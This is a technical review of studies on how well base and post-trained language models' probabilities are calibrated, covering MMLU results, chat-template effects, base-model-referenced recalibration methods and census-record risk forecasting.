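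A chat model normally receives its input in a chat template, a fixed layout with markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. If researchers test the base model on plain text and the chat model inside the template, the template may cause some of the difference between them. OpenAI's diagrams leave this question open. To address it, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested each post-trained model twice, once inside the template and once with the plain prompt they had used for the base model, with no solved examples in either case.

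The table shows the ECE of the option-letter probabilities. The last column is the share of questions the chat model got wrong inside the template, which equals the ECE it would have there if it put all its probability on one letter every time.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template | If certain of every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
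| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |
| Mean | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 | 0.271 |

The base model has the lowest calibration error in all six pairs, meaning that its probabilities most closely match how often it is right. Post-training still raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, and the template added about one more.

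Within each family, the larger chat model has the lower calibration error, but mainly because it makes fewer mistakes. The values in the last column vary little with model size and a lot with developer. Both Gemma chat models are about as overconfident as a model can be, as the post-trained GPT-4 was. The Qwen models reach 80–90% of the maximum, and the Llama models only a little over half. "Post-training" covers many different methods, and some evidently harm calibration much more than others.

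### How much the template adds

On average, the error rises from 0.062 to 0.193 without the template and to 0.220 with it, so about five sixths of the increase comes from post-training itself. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that post-training is the main source of miscalibration and that the template makes it worse.

That is a fair summary for Qwen and Gemma, but not for Llama. Post-training added 0.051 to the error of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and the template added another 0.049. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the template added slightly more than post-training (0.029 against 0.022). Huang and colleagues had similarly found that a plain prompt removed 85% of the extra near-certain errors of Llama 3 8B.

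The two prompts also differ in wording. The plain one introduces "a multiple-choice question (with answer)", as a textbook might, while the one in the template contains an instruction to answer the question. Some of the template's apparent effect could come from this instruction.

### How many questions the test used

The paper doesn't state how many MMLU questions the models answered. Fifteen of the eighteen accuracies match a whole number of correct answers out of 285. A percentage with two decimals has about a 3% chance of matching by luck, so we would expect less than one match among eighteen. The other three all belong to post-trained Gemma models.

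MMLU also has a set of exactly 285 questions, five per subject, which Hendrycks and colleagues kept separate from the test set for use as solved examples in prompts. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues may have used these questions or drawn five per subject from the test set of about 14,000. Neither their paper nor its publication record links to code that would settle this, so the figure of 285 remains an inference, though a strong one.

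The number of predictions also depends on the scoring. All-option scoring would give 1,140 predictions from 285 questions, but the Brier score of the small Gemma chat model rules it out for the option letters, as the model's ECE already suggested. If a model gets a question wrong, its average squared error over the four options is at most 0.5, which happens when it puts all its probability on one wrong letter. If it gets the question right, the average is at most 0.1875, which happens when it barely prefers the right letter to the other three. This model is right 58% of the time, so its all-option Brier score can't exceed

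$$0.42\times 0.5+0.58\times 0.1875\approx 0.32.$$

The paper reports 0.416, almost exactly what a model certain of every answer would get under top-answer scoring. The option-letter test has only 285 predictions per model.

On a test this small, even a perfectly calibrated model would show some calibration error by chance. Its expected ECE would be between 0.050 and 0.066 if the ten bins were equally full, using the Brier scores as estimates of $p(1-p)$. The study's equal-width bins fill unevenly, which lowers the expected ECE to roughly 0.04 for the most accurate base model and 0.055 for the least accurate.

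Of the six base models, only the larger Gemma, at 0.103, is clearly worse than that.

The test is also too small to rank the other five. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a study of gender bias in language models, measured the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 771 sentences, then recomputed it on random subsets. Across subsets of 250 sentences, the ECE had a standard deviation of 0.015. Independent samples would vary somewhat more, because subsets that each contain a third of the sentences overlap. A difference of 0.02 between two base models, such as Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B, could easily disappear with other questions.

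Differences in accuracy also complicate comparisons between model sizes. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the upward bias in the ECE depends on a model's accuracy. The smaller base models here are less accurate, so chance adds more to their measured calibration errors, and a larger model could look slightly better calibrated even if it isn't. The results show no clear trend with size anyway, because the larger Gemma base model was worse calibrated than the smaller one.

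Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report no significance tests for the differences between base and chat models, the effect of the template, or the differences among base models, though such tests would have helped. They report them only for a later experiment on who supplies the answer. For the ECE, they resampled the data at random 1,000 times and checked how much the difference between two conditions varied.

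The difference between base and chat models is at least 0.098 in five of the six pairs, several times the change that a different sample of questions would plausibly produce. The larger Llama's gap is only 0.05, so it is less certain. The template's effect is smaller still, averaging 0.027. In the later experiment, which had about four times as many predictions, an ECE difference of 0.045 on MMLU was significant and one of 0.025 was not. The template raised the error in all six pairs, which is some evidence that its effect is real, but the size of the effect for any one model is uncertain.

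### The same models on the whole exam

The open base models are much better calibrated on a larger test, so these results probably overstate how far they fall behind GPT-4's base model, which had an ECE of 0.007. *Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, 2025) used all 14,042 questions in the MMLU test set and an almost identical plain prompt for base models. Three of its pairs also appear in the 2026 study.

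| Model | Base, 2026 study | Base, whole exam | Chat, 2026 study | Chat, whole exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.005 | 0.167 | 0.038 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.012 | 0.109 | 0.049 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.017 | 0.421 | 0.204 |

All three base models have much lower errors on the whole exam, as we would expect if chance produced most of the error on the small test.

The scoring probably differs too. *Mind the Gap* defines ECE by the model's predicted answer, but its figures look like all-option scores, which count the model's probability for every answer option. Its error for the Gemma chat model is 0.204, about half of the 2026 figure. A model with the same accuracy that was certain of every answer would have an all-option score of 0.211, only slightly higher. If the figures are all-option scores, the whole-exam errors in the table should be roughly doubled for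 comparison with the 2026 study. The base models would then have errors of about 0.01 to 0.035, still well below 0.06.

The uncertainty about scoring makes little difference to the comparison with GPT-4. If the whole-exam figures are all-option scores, the smaller Llama's 0.005 is comparable to GPT-4's 0.007. If they are top-answer scores, which are usually higher for the same model, the Llama's all-option score is probably even lower than 0.005. GPT-4 is not the only model with very good calibration on MMLU. Seven of the eleven base models in *Mind the Gap* had errors below 0.012, including models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and the French company Mistral.

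The results for chat models differ more than scoring can explain. Doubling the smaller Llama's 2025 error still gives less than half of the 2026 figure. The 2025 prompt included an instruction to reply only with "Answer:" and a letter, which may have helped. The setups may have differed in other ways, since the base version of Gemma 3 4B got 58% right on the whole exam but only 49% in the 2026 study, a larger difference than chance readily explains.

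The measured error can also depend on how the prompt handles the space after "Answer:". A researcher can include the space in the prompt and read the probability of the token "D", or leave it out and read the probability of " D", a single token that includes the space. The second method matches how these models normally split text. It lowered the Gemma base model's error from 0.074 to 0.017, and all the whole-exam figures above use it.

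With this method, the smaller Llama base model stayed well calibrated under most changes to the prompt. Its calibration error was 0.004 to 0.006 with five random orders of the options, and 0.011 to 0.021 on versions of the exam in five other languages. Putting the options before the question raised the error to 0.027 and cut accuracy from 64% to 48%. When the model reasoned step by step before choosing a letter, the error rose to 0.038, although accuracy improved to 70%. So even on the same exam, a base model's good calibration can depend on whether it answers immediately.

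Other multiple-choice benchmarks gave less uniform results:

- On TruthfulQA, the base versions of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B had errors of 0.101 and 0.071.
- On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the older Llama 2 7B had an error of 0.090.

These tests have 817 and 2,365 questions, so errors this large can't be due to chance. The exam claim holds well for most of these models on MMLU, but it doesn't necessarily hold for every exam with lettered options.

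Post-training doesn't always make option-letter probabilities less well calibrated. It clearly harmed Llama 3.1 70B's calibration on MMLU, but the chat version was better calibrated than the base version on four of the five additional benchmarks. On HellaSwag, with about 10,000 questions, the chat version had a calibration error of 0.012, against 0.030 for the base version. For Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B, the base version was better calibrated on all five.

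### Asking about each option

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models directly for their confidence. They proposed each of the four options in turn and asked either whether it was correct or how confident the model was in it. These results are all-option scores. If the inference about sample size is right, they are based on 1,140 predictions, and chance would add about 0.02 to 0.03 to the scores.

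The researchers took each model's most probable reply from 0% to 100% as its percentage, rather than letting it write one freely. They first applied a correction meant to stop shorter replies from having an advantage.

The table compares the base models' percentages with a baseline model that gives every option the same confidence $c$. One option in four is correct, so the baseline's ECE is $|c-0.25|$ and its Brier score is $0.1875+(c-0.25)^2$.

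| Base model | P(True): ECE | P(True): Brier | Percentage: ECE | Percentage: Brier | Brier of a constant percentage with the same ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 | 0.193 | 0.348 | 0.317 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 | 0.099 | 0.173 | 0.141 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.173 | 0.454 | 0.418 | 0.394 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 | 0.142 | 0.404 | 0.338 | 0.350 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 | 0.188 | 0.456 | 0.393 | 0.395 |
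| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 | 0.180 | 0.521 | 0.447 | 0.459 |

Gemma 3 4B has the lowest P(True) ECE, at 0.021, but its Brier score of 0.188 is what it would get by giving every option 25%. The larger Gemma's Brier score is only slightly better, although that model picked the right letter 73% of the time in the ordinary test. Llama 3.1 70B is the only base model here whose P(True) is both well calibrated and informative. Qwen3 30B has a fairly high ECE but a better Brier score than either Gemma, so its P(True) is more useful for telling right options from wrong ones.

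The written percentages are much worse. Five of the six base models did about as well as, or a little worse than, they would have by giving the same far too high percentage every time. For Gemma 3 27B, that percentage would be about 77%, though only a quarter of the options are correct. Llama 3.1 70B is again the exception, but its error is still 0.173. Confidence phrases gave errors between 0.27 and 0.41.

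These results are serious evidence against the general claim, because the same models' letter probabilities were well calibrated on the same questions. They are less surprising for models trained to continue text, since few texts follow an exam answer with an accurate confidence percentage. The prompts also contained no solved examples to show what the percentages should mean, and Anthropic's base models needed examples before their P(True) became reasonably calibrated.

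Post-training worsened calibration with all three methods. Every base model had a lower ECE than its chat version, with or without the template. With the template, the chat models' average error was 0.29 for P(True) and 0.61 for percentages, compared with 0.10 and 0.39 for the base models.

### Whose answer it is

In the chat template, the proposed answer can appear in the assistant's message, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that chat models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared in the assistant's message. The average increase was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. Calibration was also worse, and most of the differences were statistically significant. GPT-5.2, a proprietary model, showed the same pattern.

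They call this an "ownership bias", though the models had not chosen most of these answers, because the researchers placed each of the four options in the assistant's message in turn. They also changed the question from "your answer" to "the answer", which may account for part of the effect.

Moving the answer to the user's message changes how large the base models' advantage looks. It cut the chat models' average P(True) error from 0.29 to 0.19, still about twice that of the base models. With phrases, the chat models' average error fell from 0.50 to 0.24, lower than the base models' 0.34, and five of the six chat models did better than their own base versions.

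## Other open comparisons, and methods that treat the base model as the reference

Most of the other open comparisons come from papers that try to fix overconfident chat models. The usual fix, temperature scaling, requires questions with known answers, which are expensive to collect in fields such as medicine. Several groups avoid the need for answers by assuming that the base model's confidence is about right and adjusting the chat model's confidence to match. Their papers include some new measurements of base models, but surprisingly few given how much the methods depend on that assumption.

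### Doubt about the answer and doubt about the format

He et al. (2023) proposed an early version of this repair that needs only a few examples per task. They first compared Llama and Llama 2 base models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to the chat models Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat. The seven tasks included MMLU, logic puzzles, film reviews and toxic comments, all posed as multiple-choice questions.

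Every chat model had a higher average ECE across the tasks than its base model. The base models had their lowest ECE when they were large and had five solved examples in the prompt. Without examples, their ECE was much higher, especially for the large ones, whereas examples made little difference to the chat models.

Much of the base models' trouble came from the format of the reply. In one of the two layouts, the options were labelled A, B and so on, and without examples the base models gave all the letters together a low probability, because they tended to start their replies in some other way. A low probability for the letter A can therefore reflect doubt about whether to begin with a letter at all. He and colleagues separate the two kinds of doubt by writing the probability of a reply $y$ to a question $x$ as

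$$p(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x,F)\;p(F\mid x),$$

where $F$ is the format of the reply. Suppose a base model has a 20% chance of starting with a letter, and would pick A 80% of the time if it did. The raw probability of A is 0.16, so the model looks badly underconfident even if A is right 80% of the time.

Solved examples fix this by showing the model that it should reply with a letter. The second layout, which labels the options (A), (B) and so on, has a similar effect because much of the model's uncertainty about format goes into the probability of the opening bracket instead of the letter. The gap between zero-shot and five-shot calibration was clearly smaller with this layout. Rescaling the letters' probabilities to sum to 1 also removes the uncertainty about format, so a study that rescales them can find good calibration where a study of raw probabilities finds severe underconfidence.

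The paper explicitly assumes that base models are calibrated once they have settled on the format. The five-shot results support this assumption for these models.

He et al. also tracked the confidence of two models through post-training. Llama 7B's confidence rose during both instruction tuning and PPO. Mistral 7B's stayed the same during instruction tuning and rose sharply during DPO. The instruction-tuned Mistral was the only post-trained model they found that kept its base model's calibration on exam questions.

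### Fitting a temperature without answers

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, developed a repair that needs no labelled examples. Let $p_k$ be the base model's probability for option $k$, and let $q_k$ be the chat model's probability after dividing its logits by a temperature $T$. The obvious approach is to choose the $T$ that minimises the average of

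$$\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

over a set of unlabelled questions. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

Fitting this temperature on all questions tends to make the chat model underconfident, because the two models sometimes choose different answers. The base model's confidence estimates how often the base model is right, so a chat model that has the same confidence but is right more often will be underconfident by the difference in accuracy. This effect is usually small, since post-training raised accuracy by only about four percentage points in the six pairs that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested.

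Disagreements do more harm by distorting the temperature. Suppose the chat model gives 0.97 to A and 0.01 to each of the others, while the base model gives 0.05 to A and 0.85 to B. A temperature can flatten the chat model's probabilities, but it can't move B ahead of A. The closest match gives every option 25%, which requires an infinite temperature. Since one temperature has to serve all questions, cases like this pull it too high. When Luo and colleagues fitted a temperature for Yi-1.5-9B-Chat using only disagreements, it kept rising throughout training.

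Their solution, DACA, fits the temperature only on questions where the two models give the same answer, then applies it to all questions.

Luo and colleagues claim that the best temperature for a question is infinite whenever the base model gives the chat model's choice less than an even share of the probability. This is too strong. If the chat model gives 0.50 to A and 0.48 to B, and the base model gives 0.20 to A and 0.78 to B, flattening all four options makes the match worse. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, derive the correct condition. For a single question with $K$ options and chat-model logits $z_k$, the best temperature is finite if and only if

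$$\sum_k p_k z_k>\frac1K\sum_k z_k,$$

meaning that the base model's probabilities favour options with above-average logits in the chat model.

Some disagreements are therefore useful, and leaving them all out discards a lot of data. In *SupportCal*, the median disagreement rate was 29% on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, and 47% on MathQA, a set of mathematics word problems. The paper's method keeps the disagreements but gives them less weight. If the base model gives a probability of 0.40 to the chat model's choice and 0.50 to its own, the ratio is 0.8. The method multiplies this by the average of the same ratio for a few other base models, so an average of 0.5 would give the question a weight of 0.4.

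Both methods reduce calibration error a lot. Across twelve chat models on MedMCQA, the average ECE was 0.319 without correction, 0.067 with DACA and 0.051 with SupportCal. Across seven chat models on MathQA, it was 0.264 without correction, 0.078 with DACA and 0.057 with SupportCal.

### The base models' own errors

Luo and colleagues report calibration errors for three base models, all on MedMCQA. They used these models as references to recalibrate two much larger chat models from other developers, OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The table gives the top-answer ECE with ten bins and no solved examples in the prompt. The "±" values are standard deviations over five random data splits.

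| Base model used as reference | Its own ECE | GPT-4o after repair (0.212 before) | DeepSeek-V3 after repair (0.205 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.095 ± 0.008 | 0.080 | 0.071 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.070 ± 0.001 | 0.078 | 0.070 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.044 ± 0.007 | 0.070 | 0.067 |

The spreads understate the uncertainty, because each split's test set is 70% of the same pool of questions. The figures would probably vary nearly twice as much across fresh sets of questions. The Qwen figure may also be a copying error, because the paper gives the same value and spread (6.990 ± 0.102 percentage points) for the repaired DeepSeek-V3 in that row.

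These errors are too large to be mostly due to chance, since another repaired chat model had an error of 0.017 on the same dataset. They are also larger than the errors of most open base models on all of MMLU, even when those models' errors are doubled to allow for all-option scoring. "Well calibrated" is a generous description of Llama 3 8B here, but it was clearly better calibrated than three post-trained versions of it, made with different methods, which had errors of 0.162, 0.170 and 0.233 in the same paper.

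Luo and colleagues also tested the three stages of Tülu 3, the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B that Huang and colleagues had studied with trivia questions. Its ECE on MedMCQA was 0.149 after instruction tuning, 0.251 after DPO and 0.252 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Most of the increase after instruction tuning came from DPO, as it did for Mistral.

The other two repair papers add little about base models. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes base models as well calibrated and includes reliability diagrams that compare one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, with post-trained versions on MMLU. Its tables of calibration errors cover only chat models.

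*SupportCal* describes base models as "generally better calibrated" than their post-trained versions. The phrase comes from the caption to a set of reliability diagrams for pairs of models that the researchers chose as representative, all tested on MedMCQA. The caption doesn't cover MathQA or the paper's third dataset, on tweet sentiment. The comparison also doesn't show that base models are well calibrated, because a base model could be better calibrated than chat models with an average error of 0.32 and still be poorly calibrated.

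In the results printed in the three papers, no base model is worse calibrated than its chat version. Exceptions in other work include He and colleagues' instruction-tuned Mistral, which was as well calibrated as its base model, and Llama 3.1 70B, whose chat version was better calibrated than its base model on four benchmarks in 2025.

### Studies of chat models alone

The largest of these surveys of calibration has no base models in it. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets, with two prompts and about 600,000 answers in total. Most of the models were clearly overconfident. (The word "base" does appear in the paper's tables, but it refers to a chat model that answers every question, as opposed to one that may abstain.)

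Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning harms calibration. This doesn't follow from their data alone, because the data would look the same if the base models had been just as overconfident. The evidence about base models comes from Anthropic's 2022 study, which used different models, questions and prompts. Plaut and colleagues write that this study has essentially "a sample size of one" because it tested only one series of models.

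They also found no significant correlation between a model's accuracy and its calibration error (−0.21), and inferred that calibration does not improve as models become more capable. But with 14 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.67 to 0.36, so calibration could still improve fairly strongly with accuracy. They have better evidence that the probabilities remain informative. GPT-4 Turbo's confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 86% of the time, and more accurate models generally did better on this measure.

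### Whether a successful repair confirms the premise

Even if matching a chat model to its base model fixes the chat model's calibration, that doesn't show that the base model was well calibrated, because an overconfident model will improve when matched to almost any less confident reference.

Suppose a chat model always gives its answer 97% confidence and is right 70% of the time, so its ECE is 0.27. If the reference chooses the same answers with a fixed confidence, copying that confidence lowers the chat model's ECE whenever it is between 43% and 97%. For example, copying a reference that always gives 50% lowers the ECE from 0.27 to 0.20, even though the reference is itself off by 20 percentage points.

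The mathematics of the fit leads to a stronger version of this objection. Setting the derivative of the average divergence to zero shows that the best finite temperature satisfies

$$\sum_n\sum_k q_{nk}z_{nk}=\sum_n\sum_k p_{nk}z_{nk},$$

where $n$ runs over the questions used in the fit. The base model appears only on the right-hand side, as a single total. Any other reference with the same total gives the same temperature, including one that is far too confident on half the questions and far too cautious on the rest. With labelled data, the right-hand side would be the total of the chat model's logits for the correct answers. A successful repair is therefore evidence that the base model's total is close to that one, which is much weaker than calibration at every level of confidence.

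The results fit this. When Luo and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to recalibrate its three post-trained versions, the versions' calibration errors fell to about 0.07, lower than Llama 3 8B's 0.095. The choice of reference made little difference to GPT-4o. Gemma's error was less than half of Llama's, but using Gemma as the reference instead improved GPT-4o's result by only one percentage point. Luo and colleagues emphasise that better-calibrated references gave better results for both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but three references would rank in this order by chance one time in six.

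Even an excellent reference doesn't guarantee a good repair. On the whole of MMLU, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had an error of just 0.005 in 2025. Yet when the Dual-Align paper used it to repair its chat version on MMLU, matching confidence worked poorly:

| Method | ECE of the chat model |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.108 |
| Match the base model's confidence on all questions | 0.103 |
| Match it only where the answers agree (DACA) | 0.078 |
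| Match how the answer forms across layers | 0.061 |
| Combine confidence and layers (Dual-Align) | 0.029 |
| Temperature fitted with correct answers | 0.015 |

The layer-based method finds the layer at which the two models diverge most sharply, then measures how evenly the support for the chosen answer is spread over the later layers. It sets the temperature so that this spread is similar in both models. The spread is not a probability of being right, so the method's success provides little evidence about whether the base model's probabilities are calibrated.

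The results also depend heavily on the setup. On MedMCQA, DACA left Gemma 3 27B with an error of 0.269 in the Dual-Align paper but only 0.039 in *SupportCal*. The latter is more consistent with what Luo and colleagues found for this model with related corrections. (The Dual-Align paper also repeats Gemma 3 27B's uncorrected error, down to the last digit, in a row for Qwen2.5 14B.)

Luo, Lin and colleagues fitted temperatures on the agreements, then gradually added the disagreements back at full weight. Calibration was best with roughly half of the disagreements included. Since disagreements tend to push the temperature up, the temperature was probably too low for most models when fitted on agreements alone and too high when fitted on all questions. These opposite errors can offset each other in a mixture, so the good result need not have much to do with the base model's calibration.

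A model can have a low ECE after repair even when its confidence carries little useful information. Luo and colleagues had six chat models write answers to TruthfulQA questions and then say whether each answer was correct. The reference was Qwen2.5 32B for all the Qwen models and Llama 3 70B for both Llama models. Repair lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 0.310 to 0.052. But its Brier score was then 0.252 and its average log loss 0.698, both slightly worse than the 0.250 and 0.693 that a model gets by giving every answer 50%. None of the six repaired models did better than that on either measure.

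Some recalibration methods don't use a base model. Jin and colleagues fine-tune a chat model on labelled examples, with the training loss adjusted to make its predictions less concentrated. They reason that chat models are overconfident and that a model which spreads its probability evenly is underconfident, so there should be a well-calibrated point between the two. Anthropic's single temperature of 2.5 also worked without a reference in 2022. CAPE averages a chat model's answers over different orders of the options. In *SupportCal*, CAPE's average error on MathQA was 0.075, slightly lower than DACA's 0.078.

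On MedMCQA, however, DACA's average error was 0.067, compared with 0.180 for CAPE. This result is the best argument for the premise. Before correction, the chat models' errors ranged from 0.21 to 0.50, so they needed different amounts of correction, and using the base models as the reference usually gave about the right amount. An arbitrary cautious reference would be unlikely to do that for twelve models, so the base models' confidence was probably about right on average on these medical questions.

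The same reasoning gives less encouraging results on other tasks. DACA left calibration errors of 0.138 to 0.217 on tweet sentiment, and 0.198 for Yi-1.5-9B on MathQA. The base models may have been poorly calibrated on these tasks, but DACA can also leave large errors when the base model is well calibrated. Only measuring the base models directly would show which happened here.

Tan and colleagues' method tests the base model more directly. In one version, they feed the chat model's answer to the base model and use the average probability it assigns to the answer's tokens as the confidence, without adjusting it by a temperature. If that confidence matches how often the answers are right, the calibration comes from the base model's own probabilities, at least when it judges answers that another model wrote.

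## Predicting uncertain outcomes from US census records

An exam question has one right answer, so a model is uncertain about it only because of gaps in its own knowledge. If the model is calibrated, its probabilities match those gaps. Many practical questions would be uncertain even to the best possible forecaster. Suppose we know a 50-year-old man's job, education and weekly hours, and want to predict whether he earns more than $50,000. Some men with exactly that record do and others don't, so the best possible forecast is a probability such as 0.6. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric.

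In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested base models on predicting uncertain outcomes from US census records and found them poorly calibrated. Their results are the clearest published counter-example to the general claim that base models are well calibrated. They also count against a broad reading of the exam claim, because half of the tests used lettered options.

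### The records and the two prompts

The records come from the 2018 American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau survey that covers about 3.2 million people. The researchers' software, folktexts, writes each record out as a list of short sentences, such as "Age is: 50 years old". The model then has to predict one fact that the list leaves out:

- Income: does this employed person earn more than $50,000 a year?
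- Employment: does this person have a job?
- Moving: has this person, aged 18 to 35, changed address in the past year?
- Commute: does this person take more than 20 minutes to get to work?
- Insurance: does this person, who is under 65 and has an income below $30,000, have public health insurance?

Cruz and colleagues tested eight base models with 2 to 141 billion parameters, the post-trained version of each, and GPT-4o mini. No prompt contained solved examples.

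The multiple-choice prompt offers two options, A and B. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, rescaled the probabilities of the two letters to sum to 1, and averaged the results. The numeric prompt asks for the probability as a number between 0 and 1. It starts the answer with "0.", and the model's most probable next digits complete the number.

The researchers computed the ECE from the probability of the outcome itself, such as a high income, using ten equal-width bins. The income test covered 160,000 people, so chance adds at most about 0.003 to the ECE. They also report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen high earner gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low earner. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. For comparison, they trained XGBoost, a standard method for tables of data, on 1.5 million records. It had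 an ECE of 0.00 but was right only 82% of the time, so a model can be well calibrated on this task even though it can't predict outcomes with certainty.

### Both kinds of model do badly

The table gives the ECE on the income task, with the base models' AUC under multiple choice in the last column.

| Model | Base, letters | Post-trained, letters | Base, number | Post-trained, number | Base AUC, letters |
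|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Yi 34B | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.62 |

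With letters, the base version has the lower error in six of the eight pairs. The average error is 0.20 for the base models and 0.33 for the post-trained models, but most of that difference comes from the two post-trained Gemma models, which predicted a high income for everyone with near certainty. Without the Gemma pairs, the averages are 0.21 and 0.23.

The next table shows each task's ECE, averaged over the eight pairs. The last column shows the ECE of a forecaster who gives everyone a 50% chance of the outcome. That ECE depends only on how common the outcome is.

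| Task | Base, letters | Post-trained, letters | Base, number | Post-trained, number | 50% for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Employment | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | about 0.05 |
| Moving | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Commute | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Insurance | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

On four of the five tasks, the base models' average error with letters is higher than that of the constant forecast, which shows how far their probabilities were from the real frequencies. This doesn't make the base models worse forecasters, because a constant forecast can't distinguish one person from another.

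A few base models had low calibration errors, though some of these are trivial. Gemma 2B had an ECE of 0.01 on employment when answering with letters, but its Brier score was 0.24, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would get by giving everyone a 50% probability.

### Too close to the middle, or too far from it

When the models answered with letters, the base models' scores clustered around 0.5, while the post-trained models often gave scores near 0 or 1. The two versions of Llama 3 70B rank people equally well but differ in confidence. The base version was right 70% of the time with an average confidence of about 63%. The post-trained version was right 69% of the time with an average confidence of about 91%.

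The base model's ECE of 0.20 is too large to be explained by seven points of underconfidence alone. Its scores are also centred too high. In the income test, 37% of people earn more than $50,000, so scores that average 0.5 have an ECE of at least 0.13, whatever their spread.

The spread is also far too small. If a model is calibrated, the variance of its scores equals the variance of the outcome minus its Brier score. For XGBoost on the income task, that is

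$$0.37\times 0.63-0.13\approx 0.10,$$

which is a standard deviation of about 0.32. For a logistic regression, a simpler model that ranks people slightly worse than Mixtral 8x7B does, the same sum gives about 0.23. Base Mixtral's scores had a standard deviation of between 0.02 and 0.06, depending on how many facts about each person the prompt included. Those of its post-trained version ranged from 0.16 to 0.41.

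More facts helped the models rank people. Cruz and colleagues started with two facts per person and added two at a time, and the AUC rose at each step for every Llama and Mistral model in the experiment. The calibration of the base Mistral models tended to get worse with more facts, probably because the true probabilities spread out while the models' scores hardly changed.

The claim in the paper's abstract that base models consistently overestimate uncertainty is too strong. On the income task, three of the eight base models (Llama 3 8B and both Gemmas) were right less than half the time. Confidence in the top answer to a two-option question is always at least 50%, so these three models must have been overconfident on average. Their scores were mostly a little above 0.5, so they predicted a high income for far too many people.

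These errors also differ by race. Scores near the middle are too high for low earners, who are disproportionately Black in these data. The base models therefore tended to overestimate the incomes of Black people relative to those of white or Asian people, while most post-trained models did the opposite.

### When the model writes a number

The pattern reversed with the numeric prompt. Base models were now the more overconfident group, and post-trained models showed little over- or underconfidence. Post-trained models had the lower ECE in 25 of the 40 combinations of model pair and task, base models did in 13, and two were ties. GPT-4o mini's ECE on income fell from 0.24 to 0.05.

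Some of the base models' results suggest that the prompt failed. On income, Gemma 2B had an AUC of 0.50, an accuracy of 63%, and both an ECE and a Brier score of 0.37. A model that gave everyone a probability near zero would get the same figures. Mistral 7B's results on commuting show an equivalent pattern.

Other base models did well on some tasks. Llama 3 70B had an ECE of 0.05 and an AUC of 0.86 on employment, and Mixtral 8x7B had an ECE of 0.07 and an AUC of 0.81 on income. So a base model can write useful probabilities without any examples, although most of the base models in the 2026 MMLU study could not. Success on one task doesn't reliably predict success on another. For example, Mixtral 8x7B's ECE was 0.24 on moving and 0.20 on insurance.

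### Whether the base models understood the question

One could argue in defense of base models that the prompt didn't make the task clear. These models continue text, so a bare census record is unlikely to elicit a forecast, and earlier studies found that base models often need solved examples.

The AUC rules out the simplest version of this objection for the multiple-choice prompt. Six of the eight base models ranked people by income better than the logistic regression, which was trained on 1.5 million labelled records. The models could not have done this without making sense of the records and the question.

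The ranking holds enough information for good forecasts. Llama 3 70B's Brier score on income was 0.20. Part of this is squared calibration error, by the decomposition that Kumar and colleagues describe, and that part must be at least 0.04, the square of the ECE. Correcting the scale would therefore lower the Brier score to about 0.16 or lower, compared with 0.18 for the logistic regression. But finding that correction takes labelled records, which an ordinary user doesn't have.

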